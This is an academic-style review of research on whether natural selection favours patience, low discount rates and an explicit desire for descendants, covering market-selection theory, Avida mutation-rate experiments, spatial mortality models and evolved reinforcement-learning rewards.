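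Suppose a population would grow by 10% a year without deaths, but in one year out of ten, on average, a disaster kills 61% of its members at random. Selection then favours a discount rate of about 10%. The disaster doesn't change this rate because it is equally likely to kill an agent that is waiting to reproduce and the offspring of one that didn't wait. Adding long-run growth, which is about zero, to average mortality, which is about 6%, would give a rate of only 6%. If the same number of deaths were independent, the population would grow by about 3% a year, and the sum would be roughly 10%.

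This result holds only if disasters affect all ages equally. If they don't, the discount rate can change over an agent's life, and Robson and Samuelson find plausible conditions under which it falls with age.

Disasters can also change the trade-off by freeing resources. Martin and Steinsaltz (2026), in *Evolution of Fast and Slow Life Histories in Resource-Constrained Populations*, model two types that use a limited resource equally well, but one reproduces and dies faster than the other. While the population is near its limit, small random fluctuations in births and deaths tend to favour the slow type. After a mass die-off, resources are plentiful and the fast type gains more from the recovery. Selection favours an intermediate pace of life, which is faster when die-offs are more frequent or severe.

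The risk of total extinction doesn't affect which discount rate selection favours within a population, because an event that kills every member leaves no survivors with one discount rate rather than another. Collins, in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, gives the example of a population that either doubles each year or is wiped out, where only the doubling affects which discount rate wins. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, instead assume that people maximise expected utility. On that assumption, they argue that people can offset the risk of their own death by having children but can't offset the risk of human extinction, which therefore always adds to their discount rate.

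Hanson's *Long Views Are Coming* predicts that the neglect of existential risks will end once the dominant actors care about the distant future. But a lineage that spends resources to prevent a shared catastrophe also saves rivals that spent nothing, which puts it at a disadvantage. Selection could still favour prevention if separate populations competed and those that neglected it died out, or if a lineage were large enough to gain most of the benefit itself.

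### When patient investors own the economy

Economists have found much stronger selection for patience in markets. Their models track shares of wealth instead of numbers of offspring. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and equally accurate beliefs, but one reinvests 99% of her wealth each period and the other reinvests 98%. After 500 periods, the more patient investor is about 160 times richer and owns over 99% of their combined wealth.

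Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, holds patience constant and finds that the investors who predict best prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, let both vary and show that, under certain conditions, discount factors and beliefs entirely determine who survives. An investor's discount factor, β, is the weight she puts on the next period relative to this one. For investors whose beliefs don't change, *The Market Organism* (2006), a draft by the same two economists, combines the two traits in a survival index:

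$$s_i = \ln \beta_i - \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_{ik}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the true probability of event *k* and $q_{ik}$ is the probability investor *i* assigns to it. The sum is zero for an investor with correct beliefs and grows as her beliefs get worse. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything.

Patience can therefore make up for inaccurate beliefs. Suppose two investors bet on a fair coin. The more patient one (β = 0.99) thinks heads has a 55% chance, while her rival (β = 0.98) knows it has a 50% chance. Her index is −0.015 and the rival's is −0.020, so she ends up owning everything. If she thought heads had a 60% chance, her index would be −0.030 and the rival would end up owning everything instead.

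These results are consistent with the growth-plus-mortality rule, under which hurrying can win, because a patient investor and a hurried replicator both put everything they can into growth. An investor who doesn't save consumes, which adds nothing to her future wealth, whereas an organism that doesn't wait reproduces, which adds to its future numbers. Anyone who applies the market results to simulated agents has to check which of these choices the agents face.

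The market results also depend on several assumptions:

- **Complete markets.** Investors must be able to trade on every possible event. Blume and Easley show that without this, attitudes to risk can affect who survives, and the result fails.
- **Limited growth.** The proof in *The Market Organism* assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, and the conclusion may fail if they grow too quickly. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, finds that survival depends on risk aversion as well as on patience and accurate beliefs. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that the less risk-averse investor survives in a growing economy. In standard models, people who are more risk-averse also gain less from extra consumption once they are rich, so they save less when they expect to be richer later.
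- **Long lives.** In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), investors die and new ones enter. Those with accurate beliefs die before they benefit much from them, and the richest people at any time are those whose bold bets happened to pay off. Programs that passed both their wealth and their beliefs to exact copies could avoid this problem, because the lineage would act like one immortal investor.

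The literature on investors who learn also contains an error. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine and colleagues) cites a theorem by Blume and Easley as showing that when discount factors differ, the more impatient person's consumption almost surely vanishes, however fast each person learns. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to that theorem. The survival index for investors with fixed beliefs is a separate result.

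### Valuing the future and planning for it

None of the life-history models requires an agent to plan. In a 1997 post, Hanson wrote that agents don't need lookahead or awareness, as long as their choices in effect give weight to future benefits. His example is children, who spend most of their time building skills that become useful years later, whether or not they think about it.

*Long Views Are Coming* treats planning ability as the harder thing to evolve. One likely reason is that long plans get little feedback. In a run of 10,000 steps, an agent's lineage can try a ten-step plan 1,000 times but a 1,000-step plan only ten times, so selection has far fewer chances to separate good long-range planners from lucky ones.

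Poor planning can also make impatience the better strategy. If population growth is 3% and mortality is 1% per period, the discount rate is 4%, so an agent should wait for a gain of 5%. If there is also a 2% chance each period that its plan fails and the reward is lost, the rate rises to 6% and the agent should take the immediate reward. Better planners face less risk of failure, so one would expect selection to lower discount rates as planning improves, but to do little to lower them before then.

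Tannira and Bettencourt point out that slower growth in a reward has the same effect on choices as faster discounting, so an agent that grabs food immediately may simply expect the food to rot. They also seem to conflate patience with planning when they write that a longer context window (the amount of text a language model can take in at once) improves performance by reducing discounting. A longer window gives the model more information, but that doesn't show that the model values later rewards more.

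### What a simulator should vary

The basic rule gives numbers that a simulation can check. These are the smallest gains for which an agent should wait one period:

| Population growth | Mortality while waiting | Smallest gain worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 1% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 1% | 11.1% |
| 0% | 10% | 11.1% |

A fast-growing population with low mortality should evolve the same patience as a static one with high mortality. But growth and mortality are hard to vary separately, because extra deaths at every age slow growth by the same amount. In a full world, growth is zero and deaths must match births. In Avida, an organism dies when a neighbour's offspring lands on it, so a population that copies itself faster also has higher mortality, which gives its members less reason to wait.

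To study shared risk, an experimenter could kill the same average number of agents in two ways, a few at random every period or a large fraction at once occasionally. If Martin and Steinsaltz are right, the occasional mass deaths should favour faster reproduction when resources are limited. Experimenters who routinely clear out part of a population to make room may be unintentionally selecting for impatience.

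Agents also need something to save. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) discusses a model by Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart in which one generation can save for the next. In that model, selection favours the "golden rule" rate of saving, which gives the highest consumption a population can sustain, so it works against saving too much as well as too little. If savings vanish when their owner dies, agents should discount the future for the full risk of death as well as for population growth. If an exact copy inherits the savings, agents should discount only for population growth. Theory therefore predicts the most patience in a population that has stopped growing and whose agents can store resources safely and leave them to their copies.

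## Do simulated populations give up reproduction now for success later?

Some heritable traits of digital organisms trade reproduction now for more reproduction later, even though the organisms can't choose between a small meal now and a large one later. For example, a program might copy itself more slowly but more safely, or die early and leave food for its relatives. An experimenter can measure how much such a trait reduces reproduction at first and how much it increases reproduction later, and then see whether selection favours it.

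### Mutation rates that evolve too low

Most mutations that affect a program harm it, so a high mutation rate means fewer viable offspring in every generation. But without mutations a population can't improve. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) used Avida to test whether selection finds the mutation rate that best balances these two effects.

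The researchers first measured which mutation rate best balanced reproduction now against success later. Each run began with 3,600 identical programs of 100 instructions. A program's speed doubled with each of 77 logic functions it could perform, and the ancestor could perform none. They ran 50 populations for about 15,000 generations at each of 15 fixed mutation rates, from one mutation per 100,000 genomes to ten per genome. The populations that ended up fittest had about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation, a rate at which roughly 99% of offspring differ from their parent.

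They then let the mutation rate evolve. Each program inherited its parent's rate, which had a 50% chance of changing slightly at each replication. The rate ended up far below 4.6 whether it started above or below that value. In populations that started at ten mutations per genome, it fell to the best rate and then kept falling.

The reduction in fitness was very large. In the table, fitness is a program's expected growth rate relative to the ancestor's, and the last column converts it into doublings. Performing one more function adds one doubling.

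| Mutation rate per genome | Final fitness (log10) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.6 | 14.45 | 48 |
| Evolving, starting at 10 | 4.61 | 15 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 | 4 |

The reason is that a mutation rate of 4.6 gave the highest fitness only from about generation 230 onward. For the first 50 generations, the lowest rate tested did best. When Clune and colleagues made programs with a rate of 4.6 compete with otherwise identical programs that never mutated, the non-mutating programs drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations. Programs with rates of 1.0 or 2.2 also beat those with a rate of 4.6 in every run, within 800 generations.

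The size of the problem depends on the fitness landscape, a map of all possible genomes on which similar genomes are neighbours and height represents fitness. On a rugged landscape, a population on a low hill has to cross a valley of unfit genomes to reach a higher one. The researchers tested this by replacing the programs with strings of ten letters, each A or B. Fitness depended only on how many Bs a string had, and the favoured number changed every 300 generations. With no valley or a narrow one, populations evolved mutation rates close to the best one. With wide valleys, their rates fell orders of magnitude below it. A population may wait a long time for a mutant to appear on the far side of a wide valley, and variants that mutate less spread in the meantime. As they spread, the wait gets longer, which gives them more time to spread further.

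The researchers also tried a different ancestor, different numbers of rewarded functions and different ways for the rate to mutate. The evolved rates were still too low, even when increases in the rate were up to 1.6 times as likely as decreases.

They call selection shortsighted, but a far-sighted agent in the same position wouldn't choose a rate of 4.6 either, because its lineage would die out within 40 generations, long before the benefit arrives at generation 230. That rate is best only for a population in which everyone has it. Hanson predicts that agents will want many descendants relative to their rivals, so this result doesn't refute him. It does count against assuming that enough selection will give a population the traits that serve it best in the long run. More generations of the same competition probably wouldn't change this, because low rates reinforce themselves.

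### Survival of the flattest

Selection can favour slow copying if the benefit comes quickly. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, started with 40 digital organisms and evolved two populations from each, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers made the programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The fast program won at low rates and the slow one won at high rates in all 12 pairs, including two in which the fast program was more than ten times as fast.

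Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain this with an example in which every mutation is either harmless or lethal. Suppose strain A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as strain B, but only one in ten of A's mutations is harmless, compared with one in five of B's. A strain's growth rate is its copying speed times the viable fraction of its offspring. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, A's growth rate is 1.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.83, and B's is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.60.

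| Offspring with a mutation | Growth rate of A | Growth rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.37 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 91% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 99% | 0.16 | 0.21 |

B wins only when more than 91% of offspring are mutants. On a fitness landscape, A sits on a tall, narrow peak and B on a lower, flatter one, so mutations reduce A's fitness more than B's. Biologists call B's advantage at high mutation rates "survival of the flattest".

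Mutations can also be harmful without being lethal. For this case, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* gives a formula for fitness peaks with smooth slopes. Suppose a typical mutation is as large as the narrow peak is wide. If genomes can vary in two independent directions, a peak twice as wide wins if it is more than 63% as high. With ten directions, it needs to be only 10% as high. The paper uses this effect to show that immediate fitness doesn't determine which lineage succeeds, so its own measure, the lineage exponent, covers all of a program's later descendants.

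A slow, robust program can invade a population of faster ones, starting from a single mutant. Wilke and Adami report that its chance of taking over depends mainly on how well its mutated offspring do, and hardly at all on its own copying speed.

But this is weak evidence for patience. Strain B makes fewer copies, but at high mutation rates more of them survive, so it is already ahead in the next generation, and the only offspring it gives up would have died. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* therefore argues that robustness to mutation is a component of fitness, like copying speed, and that the flattest are the fittest when mutation rates are high. The high mutation rates in Avida failed because their benefit came some 230 generations later, long after their rivals had won.

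The effect has held up well. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and confirmed that slow programs win at high mutation rates. But when they varied the random starting conditions between runs, the average rate at which slow programs began to win rose from 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per genome. RNA viruses usually have about one or fewer, so they doubted that the result applied to viruses in nature. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* finds the same effect in simulated organisms whose genes shape their traits indirectly. These organisms tolerate mutations better when each gene affects fewer traits and interacts less with other genes.

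Virologists have tested the effect by raising mutation rates artificially. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. One grew faster, but an average harmful mutation reduced its fitness by an estimated 44%, compared with 6% for the other, more robust population. The faster-growing population won under normal conditions, but the robust one won when the researchers added more than about 30 micrograms per millilitre of a chemical that causes mutations. A second chemical shifted the balance the same way, as did ultraviolet light in an earlier experiment on viroids, infectious RNA molecules that attack plants.

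### Environments that keep changing

A trait that helps a lineage adapt should benefit it sooner if the environment changes often. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, compared Avida populations in constant and cyclically changing environments. In the changing environments, programs evolved genomes in which a single mutation was more likely to switch the program to a different set of logic functions without harming it. After harsh cycles, the genomes also contained disabled remnants of code that had been useful in earlier cycles.

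Programs from harsh cycles switched more readily than programs from mild ones. Canino-Koning and colleagues attribute this to repeated population crashes, which kept the survivors close to genomes that could switch. The remaining lineages were those that had survived the same changes before, although their readiness to switch can look like preparation for the future. Populations from harsh cycles adapted less well to entirely new environments than those from mild cycles, which had kept more diversity.

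Clune and colleagues periodically changed which functions they rewarded, but mutation rates still stayed below the level that was best for long-term adaptation. A plausible reason is that a higher mutation rate puts every instruction at risk, whereas reorganising the genome can make useful switches more likely while keeping purely harmful mutations rare. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes a different result, which Earl and Deem got with simulated proteins. In their model, large rearrangements became more common than small mutations when the environment changed faster or by larger amounts.

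### Dying early in a crowded neighbourhood

Spatial models provide much better examples of sacrifice. Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2017), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, extend a model that they introduced in 2015. It usually has a grid of 250 by 250 squares, each of which is empty, contains food, or contains a consumer together with its food. At each step:

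- Food can spread into neighbouring empty squares.
- A consumer can reproduce into neighbouring squares that contain food.
- A consumer can exhaust its food and die, which leaves the square empty.
- A consumer can also die spontaneously, which leaves its food behind.

Consumers inherit their probabilities of reproducing and of dying spontaneously, and the two mutate separately.

Dying brings a consumer no benefit, yet spontaneous death evolved under every combination of food growth and consumption that the researchers tried in this basic model. Under one combination, consumers had a 5% chance per step of exhausting their food, so they could have lived for 20 steps on average. They evolved an additional 18% chance per step of dying spontaneously, which cut their average lifespan to about four steps. In 4.5 million attempts, consumers that never died spontaneously failed to take over a population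 of consumers that did. When the researchers switched off spontaneous death, consumers evolved to reproduce less often than they could.

Restraint succeeds here because offspring live next to their parents, so a consumer's neighbours are mostly its relatives. A long-lived consumer has more offspring at first, but its descendants then use up the food around them. A consumer that dies early leaves food that can spread into nearby empty squares, where its relatives can use it. Werfel and colleagues found that longer-lived mutants could stay ahead for dozens or even hundreds of generations before falling behind.

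That is about as long as the delay that kept high mutation rates from prevailing in Avida. But in those Avida runs, each offspring replaced a random member of the whole population, so programs with low mutation rates could spread everywhere before the benefits of a high rate appeared. On the consumers' grid, greedy lineages run out of food before they can spread far.

If the population is well mixed, restraint disappears. Suppose all consumers draw on the same pool of food. Let *v* be a consumer's chance of exhausting its food, *q* its chance of dying spontaneously and *p* its chance of reproducing into a given square. A strain can then maintain its numbers only if the fraction of squares with unclaimed food is at least

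$$\frac{v+q}{p}$$

The strain that needs the least food outcompetes the others. With the numbers above and *p* equal to 1, short-lived consumers need unclaimed food on about 23% of squares, while consumers that never die spontaneously need it on only 5%. The latter multiply until too little food remains for the short-lived ones. In simulations of this version, spontaneous death evolved to zero and reproduction to its maximum.

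Mixing can destroy the whole population. When consumers could place offspring up to two squares away on a grid of 200 by 200, they evolved to live longer and reproduce faster until they ate everything and died out, after 60,000 steps on average. On a grid of 250 by 250 they survived and evolved restraint, because two squares is a smaller fraction of that world's width. *Programmed cell death can increase the efficacy of microbial bet hedging* reports that cell death helped simulated microbe populations in which every cell had the trait, but whether the trait also won against a strain without it depended on the population's spatial structure.

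Kowald and Kirkwood (2016), in *Can aging be programmed?*, dispute the explanation. They rebuilt the 2015 model and confirmed that early death evolves, but they think its real benefit is that it lets groups move. Individual consumers in the model can't move, but when one dies, the food it leaves can spread outward and its relatives can follow, so a small group can creep across the grid towards new food. When Kowald and Kirkwood let consumers evolve the ability to move, the rate of spontaneous death fell from about 0.13 to 0.02.

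This shows that early death is partly a substitute for moving, but it doesn't rule out the original explanation. Moving also mixes the population, which should itself weaken restraint. When Werfel and colleagues let consumers move, the death rate fell from 0.18 to between 0.03 and 0.05 but stayed above zero. On either explanation the benefit goes to relatives, and Kowald and Kirkwood themselves describe the process as kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps relatives who share it.

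They argue more convincingly against another proposed benefit of early death, that it speeds up adaptation by making room for better offspring. In a model by Mitteldorf and Martins, a maximum lifespan of about five steps evolved for this reason. But every newborn's fitness in that model differed from its parent's. When the two critics made such mutations so rare that the whole population had about one useful mutation every 30 steps, short-lived agents won only 4% of contests against long-lived ones. Sexual reproduction also removed the advantage, because offspring could combine one parent's long life with the other's useful mutations. The objection about sexual reproduction wouldn't apply to programs that copy themselves whole.

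Models of disease also connect restraint with crowding. *Are parasites “prudent” in space?* finds that parasites evolve to exploit their hosts less when limited movement makes them compete with their neighbours for new hosts, although in one of its models the distance parasites spread makes no difference. Selection can also favour restraint without spatial structure. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* describes an experiment with a virus that infects bacteria in well-mixed cultures. Aggressive strains did best while uninfected bacteria were plentiful, and dormant strains gained once infection was widespread. The growth-plus-mortality rule would predict this, since reproducing sooner helps most while a population is growing fast.

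### Patient lineages without patient agents

Each consumer on the grid inherits a chance of dying, and at each step the simulator kills it with that probability. The consumer can't sense how much food is nearby, weigh the future, or choose to live longer. An observer could still predict how the consumers evolve by supposing that each lineage gives up offspring today for the sake of descendants hundreds of generations later. This patience is an as-if goal of the lineage, since no agent in it has patience as an explicit goal.

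Moving these consumers to a well-mixed world would reveal the difference. They would keep dying early while longer-lived rivals replaced them, and only new mutations could save the lineage. An agent that cared about its distant descendants and understood its new surroundings would immediately stop restraining itself. The simulations of mutation rates, robustness and lifespan contain no agents that could do this, so they can show whether selection produces lineages that look patient, but not whether it produces agents that value the future.

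A direct test would make the discount rate or the planning horizon heritable, but none of these simulations does. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, is an obvious way to do it because such programs already have an explicit discount factor, like the investors in the market models. But Tannira and Bettencourt point out that researchers mostly set this factor for computational convenience. Simulations in which it evolves seem to be uncommon.

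Such a simulation needs a carefully chosen rule for reproduction. If the experimenter scores each forager after 500 steps and copies the best, selection can't favour waiting for food that arrives at step 600. Letting agents use up stored food to make each copy would avoid this cut-off. Learning ability also has to vary separately from the discount factor, since a low discount factor might evolve only because it makes learning easier.

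The simulation results can be checked against theory. If mortality is 1% per step, the discount factor should evolve to about 0.99 in a population of constant size and to about 0.90 in one that grows by 10% per step. If the learner's estimates already include its own risk of dying, the discount factor has to account only for population growth, and the predicted values are 1.00 and 0.91.

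## Do evolved agents come to want descendants as such?

A reinforcement learner's reward determines which outcomes it learns to seek. If agents inherit their rewards with occasional errors, selection can change what they want as well as what they do. Simulations of such agents come closest to testing Hanson's prediction that evolved agents will explicitly value having descendants.

### Ackley and Littman's inherited goals

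David Ackley and Michael Littman introduced this approach in 1991. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes Ackley and Littman's model, in which agents move around a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network rates how good the agent's situation is, and the action network picks its next move. The genome fixes the evaluation network for life. It also sets the action network's starting weights (connection strengths), but these change as the agent learns.

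At each time step:

1. The agent rates its situation with the evaluation network.
2. It compares this rating with the one from the step before.
3. If the rating has gone up, learning makes the agent's last move more likely in similar situations. If the rating has gone down, learning makes that move less likely.
4. The adjusted action network picks one of the four neighbouring squares to move to.

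Agents gain energy by eating, and die if they run out or meet a predator. Those with enough energy reproduce, alone or with a nearby partner. Offspring inherit the genome, with mutations, but nothing their parents learned.

The agents are selected by whether they survive and reproduce, not by an outside score. Suppose a mutant's evaluation network rates food as bad. The mutant learns to avoid food and will probably starve before it can reproduce, so networks that rate food as good should spread. The network's rating is an explicit goal of a limited kind, because it determines which moves the agent learns to make, but the agent doesn't consult it when choosing a move.

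In Ackley and Littman's simulations, populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest on average before going extinct. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, while those that only evolved died out much sooner.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the original study for reporting few of its settings and no statistical tests. They rebuilt the model and ran each version 4,000 times, stopping any run that reached 2,000 steps:

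| Population | Average survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Evolution added only about 60 steps to what learning achieved, and evolution without learning did worse than random movement. But selection has little time to work in 2,000 steps, and Ackley and Littman's most interesting findings came from runs of more than three million.

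In those findings, the genes for rating food as good stayed much the same across the population in early generations, while the genes for innate behaviour varied. Later this reversed. Agents were born with a tendency to approach food, so they no longer had to learn it, and the genes for rating food began to vary. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which a learned behaviour gradually becomes innate. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

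Ackley and Littman also found what they called shielding, in which good innate behaviour protects a bad evaluation network from selection. An agent might approach food from birth even though its evaluation network rates food as bad. Anyone who inspected that network to learn what evolution had made the agent want would get the wrong answer.

These results count against Hanson's prediction, at least in a stable world. Selection maintained an explicit goal while agents needed it for learning, but the goal decayed once habits served the same purpose. The results don't refute Hanson, because his argument is about varied worlds.

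The model couldn't have produced a desire for descendants. In the rebuilt version, an agent perceives the nearest object of each type in four directions, along with its own health, its energy and whether it is in a tree. Its offspring look like any other agent. It can't decide to reproduce either, because reproduction follows fixed rules about energy. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe the agents as maximising their own survival, but their learning rule responds only to changes in the evaluation network's rating, so the agents only act as if survival were their goal.

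### The best reward can differ from fitness

If selection favours agents that leave more copies, the obvious reward to give them is fitness itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, show that this can be a poor choice. They define the optimal reward function as

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathrm{E}[F(h_r)]$$

Here $h_r$ is the life history of an agent that learns from reward function *r* in a randomly chosen environment, and *F* is the fitness of that history. The agent tries to maximise its reward, while the researchers look for the reward function that leads to the highest fitness.

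In their first experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, and its fitness goes up by one for every step it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a 10% chance per step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and this one produced the highest fitness:

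| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most for thirst because the agents are hungry nearly all the time. A hungry agent gets less reward when it is also thirsty, although thirst doesn't count towards the fitness score. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. The penalty worked best at about 0.04. When relieving thirst was too rewarding, agents didn't eat often enough.

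An agent rewarded only for eating has to learn that drinking now lets it eat later. With unlimited experience, an agent using the experiment's learning method should learn this. Disliking thirst helps because the agent has limited time to learn, so it should help a faster learner less.

The best reward can also look like curiosity. In a second experiment, agents had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agents' lives. The best reward function penalised agents slightly less for a half-open box than for a closed one. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes while they were still empty, so they were ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

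Singh and colleagues found these rewards by trying every option on a list, so no population evolved. Their results show which reward suits a lone learner, but not which would win a competition. The options covered only hunger, thirst and the state of the boxes, and none concerned offspring.

A follow-up by the same group, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that rewards differ by degree in how directly they relate to evolutionary success. It also describes earlier work with evolutionary search, in which Elfwing and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find extra rewards that improved learning, and Uchibe and Doya evolved rewards that set the agent's objective while other rewards acted as constraints. More recently, *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) placed reinforcement learners in a simulated world where other agents also evolve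 and agents can't go back and redo a bad choice. What an agent must do to survive there can change considerably over time, which is one of the conditions in Hanson's argument.

### Why selection might instil a taste for food

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want anything besides descendants. They answer that it is hard to give an agent an accurate understanding of how the world works. They prove that an agent that fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world would do strictly better by wanting only descendants. An agent that misjudges those causes and probabilities generally does better if it also wants things such as food and sex.

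In their model, an agent can accept or reject an opportunity, such as a meal that is risky to get. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Let Δ be the true amount by which eating raises the chance of success, δ the agent's estimate of Δ, and *y* the pleasure of eating, on a scale where success is worth 1. The agent eats when δ + *y* is above zero. The best value of *y* satisfies

$$\mathrm{E}(\Delta \mid \delta = -y) = 0$$

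So the agent should be undecided exactly when eating makes no difference on average. If its estimates are right in those borderline cases, *y* should be zero.

In one example, the chance of success after eating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent knows it exactly. The chance after not eating is always one third, but the agent's information about it is pure noise, spread evenly from 0 to 1. When such an agent thinks the two options are equal, eating is actually better by one sixth on average. The best *y* turns out to be one third, and the chances of success are:

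| Agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Wants only success | 50.0% |
| Also enjoys eating (*y* = 1/3) | 52.5% |
| Knows both chances exactly | 55.6% |

A taste for food makes up for a little under half of what the agent loses through ignorance. If the first agent had to interpret all its information by the same rule, rethinking its estimates wouldn't help, because it would still eat whenever the signal for eating was the higher of the two.

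Selection can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more mutations. The animal can't learn this for itself either, because births are too rare for it to find out which nutrients lead to healthy offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels credit Arthur Robson with the related point that an agent that judges foods by their effect on its number of descendants has very few results to learn from, whereas one that wants certain nutrients gets a result from every meal.

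The theory implies that agents need a separate desire only for the part of an action's value that they fail to understand. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship as well. The same should apply to status, which an agent needs to want for its own sake only if it can't foresee what status will bring.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls such desires "vicarious selectors," a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes spits out a poisonous berry, so its dislike stops a harmful behavior that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal.

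### Does better reasoning remove the need for these tastes?

Hanson would reply that abstract reasoning gradually removes the ignorance that makes such desires useful, and that changing environments make fixed desires a disadvantage. Samuelson and Swinkels's own theorem supports the first claim. Their argument also depends on how little knowledge animals can pass on. A program that copies its whole memory can give its offspring everything it has learned, including which foods lead to healthy descendants. Ackley and Littman's agents couldn't do this, so their model leaves out what may be the most important difference between animals and software.

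The second half of the reply is weaker. Samuelson and Swinkels discuss a hunter whose prey changes its migration routes every few years, while the risk of famine stays constant for thousands of generations. The hunter can observe the routes, so selection should let her beliefs decide when to hunt. But she might live through decades of plenty before a famine, so a strong appetite is safer than her judgement about whether she needs to eat. Change therefore weakens built-in desires only where agents can learn about it. If food is always nourishing, a desire for it does little harm and saves a lot of thinking.

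The reply also understates the difficulty of calculation. Heylighen argues that any realistic measure of value is physically impossible to compute, because the number of possible outcomes grows too quickly. This is a good objection to the idea that an agent could calculate how every action affects its distant descendants. But an agent can value descendants and still rely on habits, just as a chess player who wants to win follows rules of thumb. Hanson's argument requires only that the agent revise its habits when it finds that they no longer serve the goal.

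To test the reply, an experimenter has to vary how well agents understand their world separately from how much the world changes. The arguments above suggest these outcomes:

| | Stable world | World that changes in ways agents can learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor understanding** | Habits and desires for food, safety and so on | The same, with frequent failures |
| **Good understanding** | Little selection between goals | Valuing descendants has its best chance |

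Simulations should also vary how much knowledge offspring inherit and how much energy thinking uses. If thinking uses no energy, the simulation is biased towards Hanson's view from the start.

### The substitution problem

Even in the most favourable case, selection may not produce agents that want descendants for their own sake. Suppose one agent wants as many descendants as possible, and another wants coral reefs to flourish in a million years. If the second agent plans well, it will realise that it can do more for reefs with more resources and more copies that share its aim. So it gathers resources, reproduces and protects its offspring, as the first agent does. The substitution problem is that good planning can substitute for valuing descendants, because reproduction and power are useful for almost any long-term aim.

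If agents with different goals leave the same number of copies, the share with each goal depends only on the starting population, mutation bias and chance.

The reef-lover's one disadvantage is that it wants to spend resources on reefs. If it spends enough to cut its lineage's growth by 0.1% per generation, after 5,000 generations it will have about 1/150 as many descendants as a rival that spends nothing. But a patient reef-lover that understands this will wait until the competition is over, so selection would remove only the reef-lovers that spend too early.

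An agent that wants reefs must also work out that having descendants serves its aim, and sometimes it will fail. Valuing descendants directly may therefore help most at intermediate levels of ability, because poor planners need simpler desires such as hunger, and excellent planners can do equally well with almost any distant aim. If so, Hanson's prediction could hold for a while as agents improve and then stop holding, without any visible change in their behaviour. The difference would show up later, for example if competition ended and the agents that want reefs devoted their resources to reefs.

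### A goal that refers to offspring

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) seems to come closest to giving simulated agents the goal Hanson describes. The researchers designed a reward that matches an agent's success at surviving and reproducing its genes. The agents belong to families and cooperate more closely with agents that share more of their genes, whereas in most research on cooperating learners, agents either share a reward completely or don't cooperate. In two simple environments, these learners became better at surviving and reproducing their genes than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm.

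This suggests that a goal of this kind can work. It doesn't show that selection would produce one, because Abrantes and colleagues gave every agent the same fixed reward, which they describe as "given by God". They did this partly to avoid the extra computation needed to evolve rewards across generations while agents also learn within their lifetimes. They also didn't make their agents compete with otherwise identical learners that wanted food or safety, which is the comparison that matters for Hanson.

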